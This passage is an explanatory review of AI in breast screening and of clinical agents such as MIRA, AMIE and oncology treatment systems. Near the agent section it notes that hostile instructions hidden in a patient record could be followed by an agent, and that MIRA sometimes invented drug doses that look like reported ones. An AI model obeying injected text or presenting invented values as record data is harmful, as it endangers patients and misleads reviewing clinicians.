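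Establishing a reduction would have required the entire confidence interval to be below 1. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 with double reading, a gap of 11. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 in either direction. The best single estimate is still a 12% reduction, and the true figure could be larger. There is strong evidence that a service can do 44% less reading without a large increase in interval cancers.

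Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. However, interval cancers count as misses, so finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers does not fall. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the additional cancers found, whether or not finding them helped the women.

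### A normal label and a safety net

PRAIM, a study within the German screening programme, tested software that comments on a scan only when its score is clear (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software, made by Vara, labels nearly 60% of scans as normal before anyone reads them. It rates about 1.5% as highly suspicious but reveals this only if a radiologist clears the scan. An alert then marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist has to confirm or change the decision. The remaining scans carry no comment. Two radiologists still read every scan, and a consensus meeting discusses any that either finds suspicious.

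The alert appeared on 2,233 scans in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for real tumours. The team plans to find out by following the women for two to three years.

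PRAIM included 463,094 women, far more than MASAI, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, and they could first see in the worklist whether the AI had labelled it normal. Some used the AI viewer for the scans labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which had useful features for difficult cases, such as enlarging all four images at once. This moved women who were more likely to have cancer into the comparison group.

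The team learned of the problem during the study and changed its analysis. The new method estimated how likely each scan was to be in the AI group, given its readers and label. It gave the most weight to scans that were about as likely to be in one group as the other.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
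| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in cancer detection, to 17.6%, and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The team ran many checks, including one with a dummy intervention that should have shown no effect and showed almost none. The adjusted results are plausible and agree with MASAI, but they depend on a statistical model in a way that a randomised comparison does not. Vara employees also helped write the paper.

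PRAIM also indicates what would happen if nobody read the scans labelled normal. Of the women with the 154,891 such scans in the AI group, radiologists still recalled 1,905 and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving all these scans unread would have cut reading by 57% and recalls by 15%, with detection still 16.7% higher than in the comparison group.

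### Clearing scans without a human reader

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested that idea more directly. In the AI strategy, Transpara cleared the scans it rated low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with the program's support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, reports results for 31,301 women. The strategy needed 63.6% less reading than standard double reading and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

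Humans still read every scan. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the program, confirms in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the team applied both strategies to each woman in parallel, so no woman depended on the software alone. The 63.6% is the work that the AI strategy would have saved if the hospital had used only that strategy. This design is a safe and efficient way to compare two methods on the same scans, but it cannot show what happens to women, or to a clinic's habits, when the AI strategy runs without the other as a safeguard. The detection rates also leave out cancers that both strategies missed.

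The recall rate rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5%, and failed its non-inferiority test according to the trial's abstract, although Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it had passed. The AI strategy recalled seven more women per 1,000 and found one more cancer, about the same yield as standard reading, which recalled between seven and eight women for each cancer it found.

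Because leaving a scan unread cannot find a cancer, all the additional cancers and recalls must have come from the scans that radiologists read with the program's support. A clinic could use that support and still have radiologists read every scan. ScreenPoint Medical reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. For 10 of the 11, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer. These counts imply a net gain of 43 cancers, but the published detection rates imply about 30, and the company does not explain the difference.

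Results also depended on the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, the three-dimensional form of mammography, neither changed noticeably, but the strategy reduced the amount of reading by about as much.

### When a human reading is worth its cost

Software that clears some scans needs a rule for deferral. A human reading is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost.

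Let p be the probability that the woman has cancer, d the chance that the reader finds it if it is there, and B the benefit of finding it. The expected benefit is the product of the three. The cost has two parts. Every reading takes up time, which costs c. The reader may also recall a healthy woman, which happens with probability f and costs K, including her anxiety and the clinic's work. A human should therefore read the scan if

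p × d × B > c + (1 − p) × f × K

Suppose a reading costs £5, a false recall costs £300, and the reader wrongly recalls 1% of healthy women. The right-hand side is then about £8. If finding a cancer is worth £20,000 and the reader finds 70% of cancers, the rule becomes p × 0.7 × £20,000 > £8, so a human should read the scan if the probability of cancer is above about 1 in 1,750.

MASAI provides real frequencies for the rule. Lång and colleagues reported how many cancers radiologists found at each score among the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Dividing the number of cancers found at each score by the number of scans with that score gives p × d directly, because the count includes only detected cancers. The last column shows this value multiplied by the illustrative £20,000.

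| Score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found | Expected benefit per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 | £4 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | £94 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | £1,447 |

If each reading costs £8, having a radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 7 is worthwhile only if finding a cancer is worth more than about £40,600. Below that value, the software could clear about three-quarters of all scans. Two services with the same software and data could reasonably choose differently if they value finding a cancer differently.

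The same rule applies to a second human reading, except that d is now the chance that the second reader finds a cancer the first has missed. If a second reader had found three more cancers among the 6,351 women with scores of 8 or 9, the benefit would have been £9.45 per scan, slightly more than the cost. With two more cancers, it would have been £6.30, less than the cost, and one reader would have been enough. In MASAI, one radiologist read each of these scans. Even a trial of that size cannot determine whether a second reading is worth its cost, because the answer depends on a single cancer.

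The averages in the table can also mislead, because a score of 7 probably carries more risk than a score of 1. A service should therefore estimate the cancer rate for each score separately, using data from its own scanners and patients. The radiologists who found the six cancers knew that the scores were low and may have looked less closely, which would make reading seem less useful than it could be.

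Cancer can still appear after a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%, so more than half had lower scores. A human reading would help those women only if the tumour was already visible and the reader noticed it.

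Researchers often set the threshold by how much work they want to save. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of integration strategies, lists a simulation whose designers chose a threshold in advance to exclude about half of all scans. This is a practical way to plan staffing, but it doesn't make explicit how much weight is given to a missed cancer.

### More cancers found, but unknown effects on survival

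Some cancers found at screening would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes the woman to surgery or radiotherapy she did not need. Nobody can tell which individual cancers are overdiagnosed, so researchers look at the types of tumour found and at what happens in later years.

In situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, are the main concern. PRAIM found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. AITIC found 35% more in situ cancers and 10% more invasive ones, according to ScreenPoint Medical. According to Lång and colleagues, an older generation of marking software raised in situ detection by 34% and produced more false alarms without finding more invasive cancers. Its use in screening could not be justified.

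The MASAI results are more encouraging. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, and about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness. Results from later screening rounds should help to show how many belong to each group.

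*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the additional cancers detected in MASAI suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, as expected from successful early detection. But slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm can also be small and confined to the breast, so these features cannot rule out overdiagnosis.

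Overdiagnosis changes the deferral rule by lowering B, the average benefit of finding a cancer. Suppose that one in five cancers found is harmless and that treating a harmless one does £20,000 worth of harm, while finding any of the others is still worth £20,000. B then falls to £12,000, and the probability of cancer above which a human should read the scan rises from about 1 in 1,750 to 1 in 1,050.

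None of these studies reports deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are the closest available substitute, because they generally have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI support (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), but they presented these counts descriptively, not as proof of a difference. Tomosynthesis gives another reason for caution, because it finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, yet Lång and colleagues note that studies have not convincingly shown a fall in interval cancers.

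### The dispute over reading by software alone

The chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that the system "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulators allowed it. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that he expected major savings and said the software was better than people at spotting breast cancer.

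There is evidence for letting software read some scans without a radiologist. Google's detector found more of the cancers in NHS scans than the first human reader did, with slightly more false alarms. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists, finding 98% as many cancers. The UK is also short of clinical radiologists, by 30% according to Xi and Golden, who cite a forecast of 40% by 2028. If radiologists spend their days on scans that almost never show cancer, patients elsewhere in the hospital wait longer.

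Radiologists can argue that their job also includes avoiding unnecessary recalls. In Aberdeen, the detector would have recalled 14.6% of women at the threshold used for the extra review, while routine reading recalled 4.5%. When human arbitrators rejected its flags, the most common reason was that the mammogram showed no notable change from earlier ones. In MASAI, too, radiologists rejected most of the extra-high-risk flags. A service that let software decide on recalls would have to either raise its threshold and miss some cancers or recall many more healthy women. It would still need people to read the scans that the software cannot.

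Some radiologists are willing to give up readings. Wendie Berg, an American breast radiologist, told Diagnostic Imaging that replacing the second human reader in Europe is an excellent use of AI. Her judgement does not apply directly to New York, because American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram. Replacing that radiologist would leave no human reader, whereas most of the European evidence comes from services that kept at least one.

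Both sides have a stake, since hospitals would save salaries and radiologists would lose work. The evidence is strongest for using one human reader instead of two on most scans. It is weaker for having no human read low-risk scans, because the large studies either simulated this or had humans read the scans as well. It is weakest for letting software recall women without a human decision. ScreenPoint Medical acknowledges that Transpara's current approvals do not cover autonomous use.

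In EDITH, the British trial, a human will look at every image, so it will not test AI-only reading either. According to the University of Warwick, the plan is to include 660,000 women in three groups and follow them for four years after screening. That is more than six times as many as in MASAI, so the estimate of the effect on interval cancers should be much more precise.

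## How an agent works through a patient's record

An agent starts with a few lines about the patient and has to find or order any other information it needs before it can propose a diagnosis, whereas a detector receives a finished image. The agent can therefore make mistakes by failing to look something up, as well as by misinterpreting what it finds.

### The loop

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs it. They work in a loop:

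1. The program sends the model its instructions, the case so far and a list of permitted actions.
2. The model chooses an action, such as a blood test, and writes out the details in a fixed format. This is a tool call.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the case.
4. The model reads the longer case and revises its list of possible diagnoses.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model chooses the action that closes the case or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

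The model only writes text, and the program determines which actions that text can trigger. A hospital could, for example, let an agent read laboratory results but give it no tool for prescribing drugs.

A cancer patient's record may contain hundreds of documents, too many for a model to read reliably at every step. Many agents therefore use retrieval, in which a search program finds the entries that match a query and adds only those to the case. Anything the search misses has no effect on the proposal.

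Hospitals also keep their records in different systems, and Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is a standard for exchanging records between them. It divides a record into small units called resources, each with set fields. A drug order, for instance, has separate fields for the drug, dose, frequency and route into the body. Standard codes identify tests and drugs, so a blood test can be recognized even if two hospitals call it by different names. To get a scan, an agent sends a request in this format and receives an observation containing the radiologist's report. An order can follow the standard and still contain the wrong dose.

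### A simulated emergency department

Jakob Kather's group in Dresden built the agent MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) on OpenAI's GPT-4o and published the results in *Nature* in June 2026. MIRA works in a sandbox, a test version of a hospital record system with no connection to real patients. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), it has eleven tools and more than 85,000 possible actions.

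Nearly all of those actions are entries in a catalogue of 85,257 procedures, according to the supplement to Kather's *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. There are far fewer tests to choose from, with 246 blood values, 28 urine values, 176 microbiology tests and 16 types of imaging. To order an operation, MIRA first searches the catalogue, which returns up to ten matches.

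The team recreated 574 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight main conditions. Appendicitis was the most common (148 patients), and pancreatic cancer, the only cancer included, was the least common (23 patients).

A second language model played the patient. It had the documented history and list of medicines, and was instructed to answer only from those, in everyday language. MIRA received the physical examination findings from the record. When MIRA ordered a test, the program returned the earliest result on file, so that the results reflected the patient's condition before treatment. If the hospital had never done the test, the program returned "N/A".

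Under its instructions, MIRA first interviews the patient, asking one or two questions at a time. It then calls a tool named Plan, which uses the model to review the conversation and results, consider possible diagnoses and write out the next steps. The plan includes alternatives, such as a CT scan if ultrasound is unavailable. MIRA carries out the plan, calls the tool again with the new results, and calls it one last time before closing the case. The instructions do not require a probability for each diagnosis, so a hospital has no score to which it could apply a threshold.

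### A patient with a cough and fever

One example patient in the supplement has a cough, shortness of breath and fever. On examination, breath sounds are reduced on both sides. Pneumonia would explain all of this, but a blood clot in the lung (a pulmonary embolism) can also cause breathlessness. MIRA requests a long list of blood values, including D-dimer, a substance whose level rises when the body breaks down clots.

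The white cell count is 13.6, above the normal range of 4 to 10, which suggests an infection. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is slightly high, which can affect the dose of some drugs. The D-dimer result is N/A, so MIRA has to continue without it.

MIRA also orders a chest CT scan, with a note containing the symptoms and a question about pneumonia. The scan report describes dense consolidation in the upper left lung, meaning that fluid or other material has filled the air spaces. It also mentions calcified lymph nodes, usually a sign of an old infection. MIRA diagnoses pneumonia, admits the patient, continues the usual medicines and prescribes two antibiotics with doses and instructions.

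MIRA received only the written report of the scan, so a radiologist had already done the work of interpreting the images.

### Accuracy by condition

Two groups of doctors worked through 311 of the cases, using the same simulated patient and the same choice of tests. One group had four board-certified doctors with 7 to 11 years' experience, and the other had four residents and two specialists. One doctor from each group handled each case.

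The cardiologist Eric Topol reports in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that MIRA was right in 87.8% of cases and the board-certified doctors in 78.1%. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the 78.1% to a panel of six, but the figure matches the supplement's counts for the group of four. The mixed group was right in about 72% of cases by the same counts.

The table compares MIRA with the board-certified doctors, counting only patients whom one side diagnosed correctly and the other did not. The last column is calculated from the supplement's figures.

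| Condition | Patients | Only MIRA right | Only the doctor right | MIRA's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) | 45 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) | 44 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 | 19 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
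| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| All | 311 | 48 | 18 | 10 |

The overall lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference was not significant for any single condition after correction for multiple comparisons. With only four doctors, one unusually weak or strong one could also have changed the result noticeably.

In pancreatic cancer, MIRA had no lead over the doctors. The task was also unusual because some patients had already had scans or biopsies elsewhere, and the team put those findings into summaries for MIRA to look up. MIRA requested 21 of the 73 procedures that the hospital had carried out for these patients, and the doctors requested 11. This is too little evidence to judge agents in cancer care. Other groups have built specialised systems for recommending cancer treatment.

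MIRA diagnosed 30 more patients correctly than the doctors did. Appendicitis and pancreatitis accounted for 12 of the 30, and pneumonia and urinary infection for another 12. These counts do not support two claims by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*. Xing argues that conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis, account for most of MIRA's lead, and says that the gap was smallest for pneumonia and urinary infection.

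Xing is right that pneumonia and urinary infections were difficult for both MIRA and the doctors. The doctors misdiagnosed at least 8 of the 26 patients with pneumonia and 11 of the 45 with urinary infections. In a separate experiment with ten patients per condition, MIRA correctly diagnosed eight patients with each of these two illnesses and nine or ten with every other condition. Pneumonia and urinary infections are common reasons for going to an emergency department, so a hospital would encounter these weaknesses often.

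### Did the extra blood tests explain the lead?

MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood values in the original records, while the board-certified doctors requested 28.3% and the mixed group 34.6%. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that an agent that becomes more accurate simply by ordering more tests "is just expensive". Xing adds that the extra information could itself explain the higher accuracy.

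The team replied that MIRA still ordered only about half of the blood values that the hospital had measured. Extra blood values cost little and rarely harm the patient, whereas an unnecessary CT scan exposes the patient to radiation. MIRA ordered scans more sparingly. For 130 patients, it ordered a smaller share of scans that were not in the record than the board-certified doctors did, and for 22 patients it ordered a larger share. But it also more often omitted scans that the hospital had done.

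This answers the objection about cost but not the one about fairness. One of the team's checks suggests that having more information mattered a great deal. A doctor with access to all the initial findings agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all 90 cases reviewed. If that doctor reached the diagnoses independently, which is unclear from the reply, the cases are fairly easy to diagnose once the results are available. MIRA's lead may then come largely from ordering more tests, and a hospital could get much of the benefit from software that only suggests tests a doctor has left out.

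### Other doubts about the result

GPT-4o may have been trained on the cases used in the test. MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019 and is publicly available, and OpenAI does not disclose what it trained the model on. Training on the cases would have helped MIRA but not the doctors, so it could account for part of MIRA's lead. A referee asked the team to acknowledge that the results might overstate how well MIRA would do on new patients, and the team added a statement about the possible overlap. The referee also suggested testing several thousand more cases, including some from outside MIMIC-IV. The team declined, saying that its sample was already larger than those in similar studies, and promised to release its code so that others could extend the work.

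Another referee called the simulated patient a "perfect historian", because it drew on an orderly account written afterwards. Real patients may forget symptoms or not realise which ones matter. The team checked 933 conversations and found none in which the simulated patient gave away the diagnosis. The team also made 880 deliberate attempts to extract the diagnosis, and all of them failed. When the team rephrased questions, the answers stayed consistent in 99.4% of 622 comparisons.

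The team also pointed out that the doctors had questioned the same simulated patient. This makes the comparison fairer, but does not show that either side would be as accurate with real patients. The doctors also lost an advantage over the AI, because they communicated by typing and could not see or examine anyone.

Further experiments tested MIRA on 80 cases with less ideal simulated patients. Its accuracy was 94% with the ordinary simulated patient. It fell to 84% when the patient's stated sex differed from the record, 86% when the patient insisted on being healthy, and 88% when the patient kept mentioning a friend with similar symptoms who had cancer. It was 88% with patients who spoke only French, 89% with those who spoke only German, and 92% with anxious patients. Accuracy therefore fell in all six experiments. None of the differences was significant after correction, and the team told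 the referees that it had seen no decline, but 80 cases are too few to rule out a substantial loss.

Returning N/A for missing tests is unrealistic too, since a real hospital could usually do the test. It may also give the agent a hint, because the original doctors probably ordered the tests that seemed relevant. The team argued that this was safer than having a model invent plausible results, which could contradict the patient's other illnesses or medicines.

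All the original patients had needed admission, so the team created 80 more cases to test whether MIRA would send home patients who didn't need it. It admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and 9 of the 42 who did not. These errors are safer than sending home patients who need care, but they would fill beds in a busy hospital.

The referees also objected that GPT-4o had graded many of the answers and might favour a system built on the same model. The team had a board-certified doctor check a sample of the grades. The doctor agreed with 96.5% of the grades for diagnosis, and the disagreements did not systematically favour MIRA.

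### AMIE over several visits

An emergency case ends when the patient is admitted or goes home. Many other patients return, and the doctor has to remember the earlier plan and change it if the treatment has not worked. Google tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) on this kind of follow-up care, in a study that *Nature* published on the same day as MIRA's.

AMIE divides the work between two agents, one that talks to the patient and one that plans the treatment. According to Topol, the planning agent uses the full text of more than 600 clinical guidelines, drafts four plans and combines them into one in about 80 seconds. Using the full text reduces the risk that a search will return a recommendation without its exceptions.

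The study compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios from five medical specialties. Actors played the patients in typed conversations, with three visits about two days apart. Specialist doctors then rated the plans. AMIE was non-inferior to the physicians overall, and Topol gives these ratings for the third visit:

| | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Management plan | 98% | 81% |
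| Precision of treatment | 95% | 67% |
| Agreement with guidelines | 100% | 86% |

In one case, a physician wrote only that the patient should receive an antibiotic. AMIE named amoxicillin, gave the dose and duration, and included a check for penicillin allergy. This detail makes a plan easier to carry out and review, but the physician may have had the same treatment in mind.

Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh told the Science Media Centre that the comparison was somewhat uneven, because AMIE is designed around retrieving guidelines and the raters judged how well the plans followed them. Jacko also noted that many of the gains were in precision and completeness, while differences in whether the care was correct were less clear. According to Xing, doctors in an earlier study with real patients wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE did.

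The study adds evidence that an agent can update a plan as a patient's condition changes. It does not test this on the long, untidy record of a patient treated at several hospitals over many years. AMIE's developers say it is not ready for real-world use and warn of "latent reasoning errors" in its hidden intermediate steps, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

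Both studies used models that Topol calls obsolete, and current models would probably do better on the same cases. But a stronger model would not make the simulated patients more realistic.

### How agents fail on records

An agent can miss an entry that would have changed its proposal. A search for "breast cancer" might not find an old letter that says only "carcinoma, left side". MIRA's results give little indication of how often this happens, because the team left out 26 cases with incomplete data from the 600 it sampled and summarised the older documents itself. Omissions are also hard for a supervising doctor to notice, since a proposal can cite its sources correctly and still leave out the most important one.

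Agents can also invent facts. Fixed menus stop an agent from ordering a test that is not on the list, but it can still enter an invented number in a dose field. When the records gave no dose or frequency for a patient's usual medicine, MIRA sometimes supplied its own. These values may be sensible, but in the finished list they look the same as doses the patient reported.

An early mistake can affect everything that follows, because the model rereads its own earlier text at each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error in about 82% of cases, assuming the errors are independent. Later results can correct a wrong assumption, but only if the agent orders the right test. When the simulated patient kept mentioning a friend with cancer, MIRA correctly diagnosed six out of ten cholecystitis cases, down from all ten.

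Misreading a tool's output is another risk. An N/A for D-dimer means there is no result, but an agent that read it as "normal" would wrongly consider a clot less likely. The model can also change information when it fills in a form. In one of Kather's examples, MIRA correctly wrote that a patient took 6 mg of a drug daily, plus 4 mg in the evening and 4 mg at bedtime. The coded fields beside that text listed only 6 mg once a day, so pharmacy software that read only those fields would supply 6 mg a day instead of 14. A doctor who reviewed 468 of MIRA's drug orders found one error in the written dosage instructions but 11 in the numerical dose field. Hospitals therefore need to check the coded order as well as the text the doctor reads.

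Finally, a document in the record may contain hostile instructions, which an agent could follow as if they came from its user.

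## How cancer treatment recommendations are produced and judged

A cancer treatment recommendation is harder to judge than a diagnosis such as appendicitis, which surgery or later tests can usually confirm or rule out. Two specialists can reasonably prefer different treatments for the same patient, and nobody finds out how the patient would have done on the other one. Researchers therefore usually test treatment software by comparing its recommendations with those of a tumour board.

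### From findings to a ranked list

The software first has to establish the current state of the disease. The pathology report gives the type of cancer, and the scans show where it has spread and whether it has grown since the last treatment. Together they determine the stage, a standard description of how far the cancer has advanced. Gene mutations can add or rule out treatments, because some drugs work only in tumours with a particular mutation.

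Earlier treatment can rule out an option that would otherwise look sensible. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded tumor board meeting about a man with prostate cancer. An early proposal was to irradiate the area around the prostate again, but the radiation oncologist pointed out that it had already received 71.8 gray of radiation. The board dropped the idea and chose to monitor how quickly his level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, doubled.

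Guidelines link such facts to treatments. Each recommendation applies only to patients with a certain cancer and stage who have had certain treatments before and are fit enough for the next one. The software searches for recommendations that seem relevant and checks their conditions against the patient's record.

Suppose a man has bowel cancer that has spread to his liver and kept growing during chemotherapy. Software that analyses his tissue slide suggests that the tumour has a mutation in the BRAF gene. The ranked list of treatment options excludes his current chemotherapy because it is no longer working. A drug combination that targets the mutation ranks first, provided that a laboratory test confirms the mutation. A different chemotherapy ranks second, in case the test is negative. Treating only his symptoms ranks last, but would rank first if he were too frail for the other two.

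Language models generally write a ranking like this in words, without calculating a score for each option, so a doctor who wants to check the order has to check the reasons given for it.

### One agent with many tools

Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, built a cancer treatment agent on GPT-4. The team included Jakob Kather, whose group also built MIRA. The agent first chooses among several tools:

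- MedSAM outlines a tumour on a scan so that the agent can compare its area at different dates.
- GPT-4 Vision writes a report on a scan that has none.
- Three detectors examine a tissue slide for mutations in the KRAS and BRAF genes and for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair.
- The OncoKB database lists drugs for a given mutation, with the strength of the evidence for each.
- Google, the medical search engine PubMed and a calculator cover other needs.

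For one patient, the agent measured a tumour's area on two scans, divided one area by the other and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. For another, a detector's result supported the suspicion of a BRAF mutation, and the agent then looked up the matching treatments in OncoKB.

In the second stage, the agent splits the question into as many as 12 smaller ones. For each, it searches about 6,800 guidelines and other medical documents for passages with a similar meaning. This can return passages that don't answer the question. For example, a passage stating that a drug is not approved for lung cancer closely resembles the question of which drugs are approved for it. Another program therefore re-ranks the 40 closest passages and keeps the best ten. The agent then writes its answer with a citation for every one or two sentences, and compares its text with the cited passages.

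Ferber and colleagues tested the agent on 20 fictional patients, most of them with cancers of the digestive system, using real scans and slides. Four clinicians with expertise in oncology graded the answers. The percentages in the study count different things:

| Result | Share | What the clinicians counted |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary tools used | 87.5% | 56 of 64 tool calls |
| Expected content included | 87.2% | 95 of 109 items, such as a specific drug combination |
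| Questions answered | 94.0% | 63 of 67 parts of the tasks |
| Correct statements | 91.0% | 223 of 245 passages in the answers |
| Correct citations | 75.5% | 194 of 257 references |

The agent included 87.2% of the expected content, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 without tools or documents. These percentages measure how complete the answers were, not how many patients got the right treatment plan. GPT-4 alone could not measure a tumour or analyse a slide, so much of the improvement may come from having more information, as with MIRA's extra blood tests.

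The 91.0% is a share of the statements the clinicians graded, although the study's abstract describes it as a share of cases. Of the other 22 statements, 16 were wrong and 6 were potentially harmful. That is about one faulty statement per patient, so a doctor could not safely accept a plan without reading all of it.

About one in four of the agent's citations failed to support the statement it came with. Of these 63 citations, most were irrelevant and four contradicted the agent's statement. Doctors therefore still have to open the cited source, even when it is a respected guideline, so citations save them less reading time than they should.

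The agent dealt well with some contradictions. When the slide detector's result for a mutation contradicted the patient's description, the agent pointed out the conflict, recommended a confirmatory test and outlined treatments for either result. However, the team had prompted it to use its tools in these cases, so they do not show that it would have found the conflicts by itself.

Real cases would be harder than the test cases. Each test patient came with a one-page description and one or two images that a radiologist had selected from a scan. The slide detectors were trained on the same public collection that supplied the test slides, and they may rely on shortcuts like those in the Warwick study. Ferber and colleagues call their work a proof of concept.

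They also considered GPT-4 unsuitable for real patients because using it would send patients' data to a company's servers. Two models that a hospital could run itself did much worse, completing 39.1% and 7.8% of the necessary tool calls. Both date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Several agents in place of one

Some systems imitate a tumor board by giving each agent the role of a specialist. A radiologist agent can flag an error if the oncologist agent misreads a scan report. But the agents often run on the same language model and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

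Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*OMGs*, 2026) tested this design on ovarian tumours. Five agents act as chair, oncologist, radiologist, pathologist and nuclear medicine physician. Each looks up evidence for its own specialty, and they discuss the case over several rounds. The chair then writes an assessment, a treatment strategy and a list of developments that should change the plan. The process takes about two and a half minutes.

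Experts rated the recommendations from 1 to 5 for safety, fit to the patient, evidence, practicality and robustness. The first experiment used 253 past cases to compare OMGs with a single agent that received increasing amounts of information.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent with a structured case summary | 2.84 |
| The same, plus guidelines and research | 3.31 |
| The same, plus the full clinical reports | 3.98 |
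| Five agents (OMGs) | 4.27 |

Adding the full reports raised the score by 0.67, while replacing one agent with five raised it by 0.29. Based on these figures, a hospital that gives its software only short summaries would gain more from connecting it to the complete record than from adding agents.

Zhang and colleagues then ran OMGs on 59 new patients at three Shanghai hospitals and compared its recommendations with the boards' decisions. The average scores differed by less than half a point, the margin the team had set in advance for calling them equivalent. That margin is generous, because the best single agent in the first experiment would also have counted as equivalent to OMGs.

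At the hospital with 39 of the 59 patients, the boards scored higher for safety (4.87 against 4.51) and practicality (4.79 against 4.31). OMGs scored higher for evidence (4.72 against 4.49), partly because it always records its sources, which busy boards don't always do. The comparison took place offline, so it cannot show how OMGs would affect patients' outcomes.

In another experiment, trainee doctors and doctors from smaller hospitals wrote better recommendations with help from OMGs. They judged the same cases with and without it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor's first attempt at a case may have influenced the second.

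### A critic and a rule for withholding advice

An AI agent asked for a treatment plan will usually write one, even if the record lacks a decisive test result. In *TumorBoard*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system for brain tumours that can refuse to write one. Its specialist agents must submit each conclusion as a separate claim linked to its evidence. The program records the claims in a ledger and rejects circular support, in which a claim ends up as evidence for itself.

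Another agent, the critic, searches the ledger for problems such as outdated guidelines, missing tests and drugs that are unsafe for the patient. The agent responsible for a disputed claim must supply new evidence, weaken the claim or ask for human review.

A component called the safety governor then either releases each recommendation, adds a qualification, defers it to a human or blocks it. It releases treatment advice only if a current guideline supports it, the record contains every finding the guideline requires, and there is a plan for monitoring the patient. If the right drug depends on a molecular test that nobody has done, the governor should defer the decision to a human. The agent that writes the final note cannot override a block.

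Liu and colleagues tested the system on 360 constructed cases, then removed a decisive finding from the records to test whether it would defer to a doctor. It deferred in 84.2% of these cases but still made harmful recommendations in 5.8%. With the records intact, the governor reduced harmful recommendations from 11.7% to 3.9% and increased unnecessary deferrals by 4.3 percentage points. If both rates apply to the same patients, there would be 78 fewer harmful recommendations and 43 more unnecessary referrals to a doctor per 1,000 cases. That would be worthwhile if doctors have time for the referrals.

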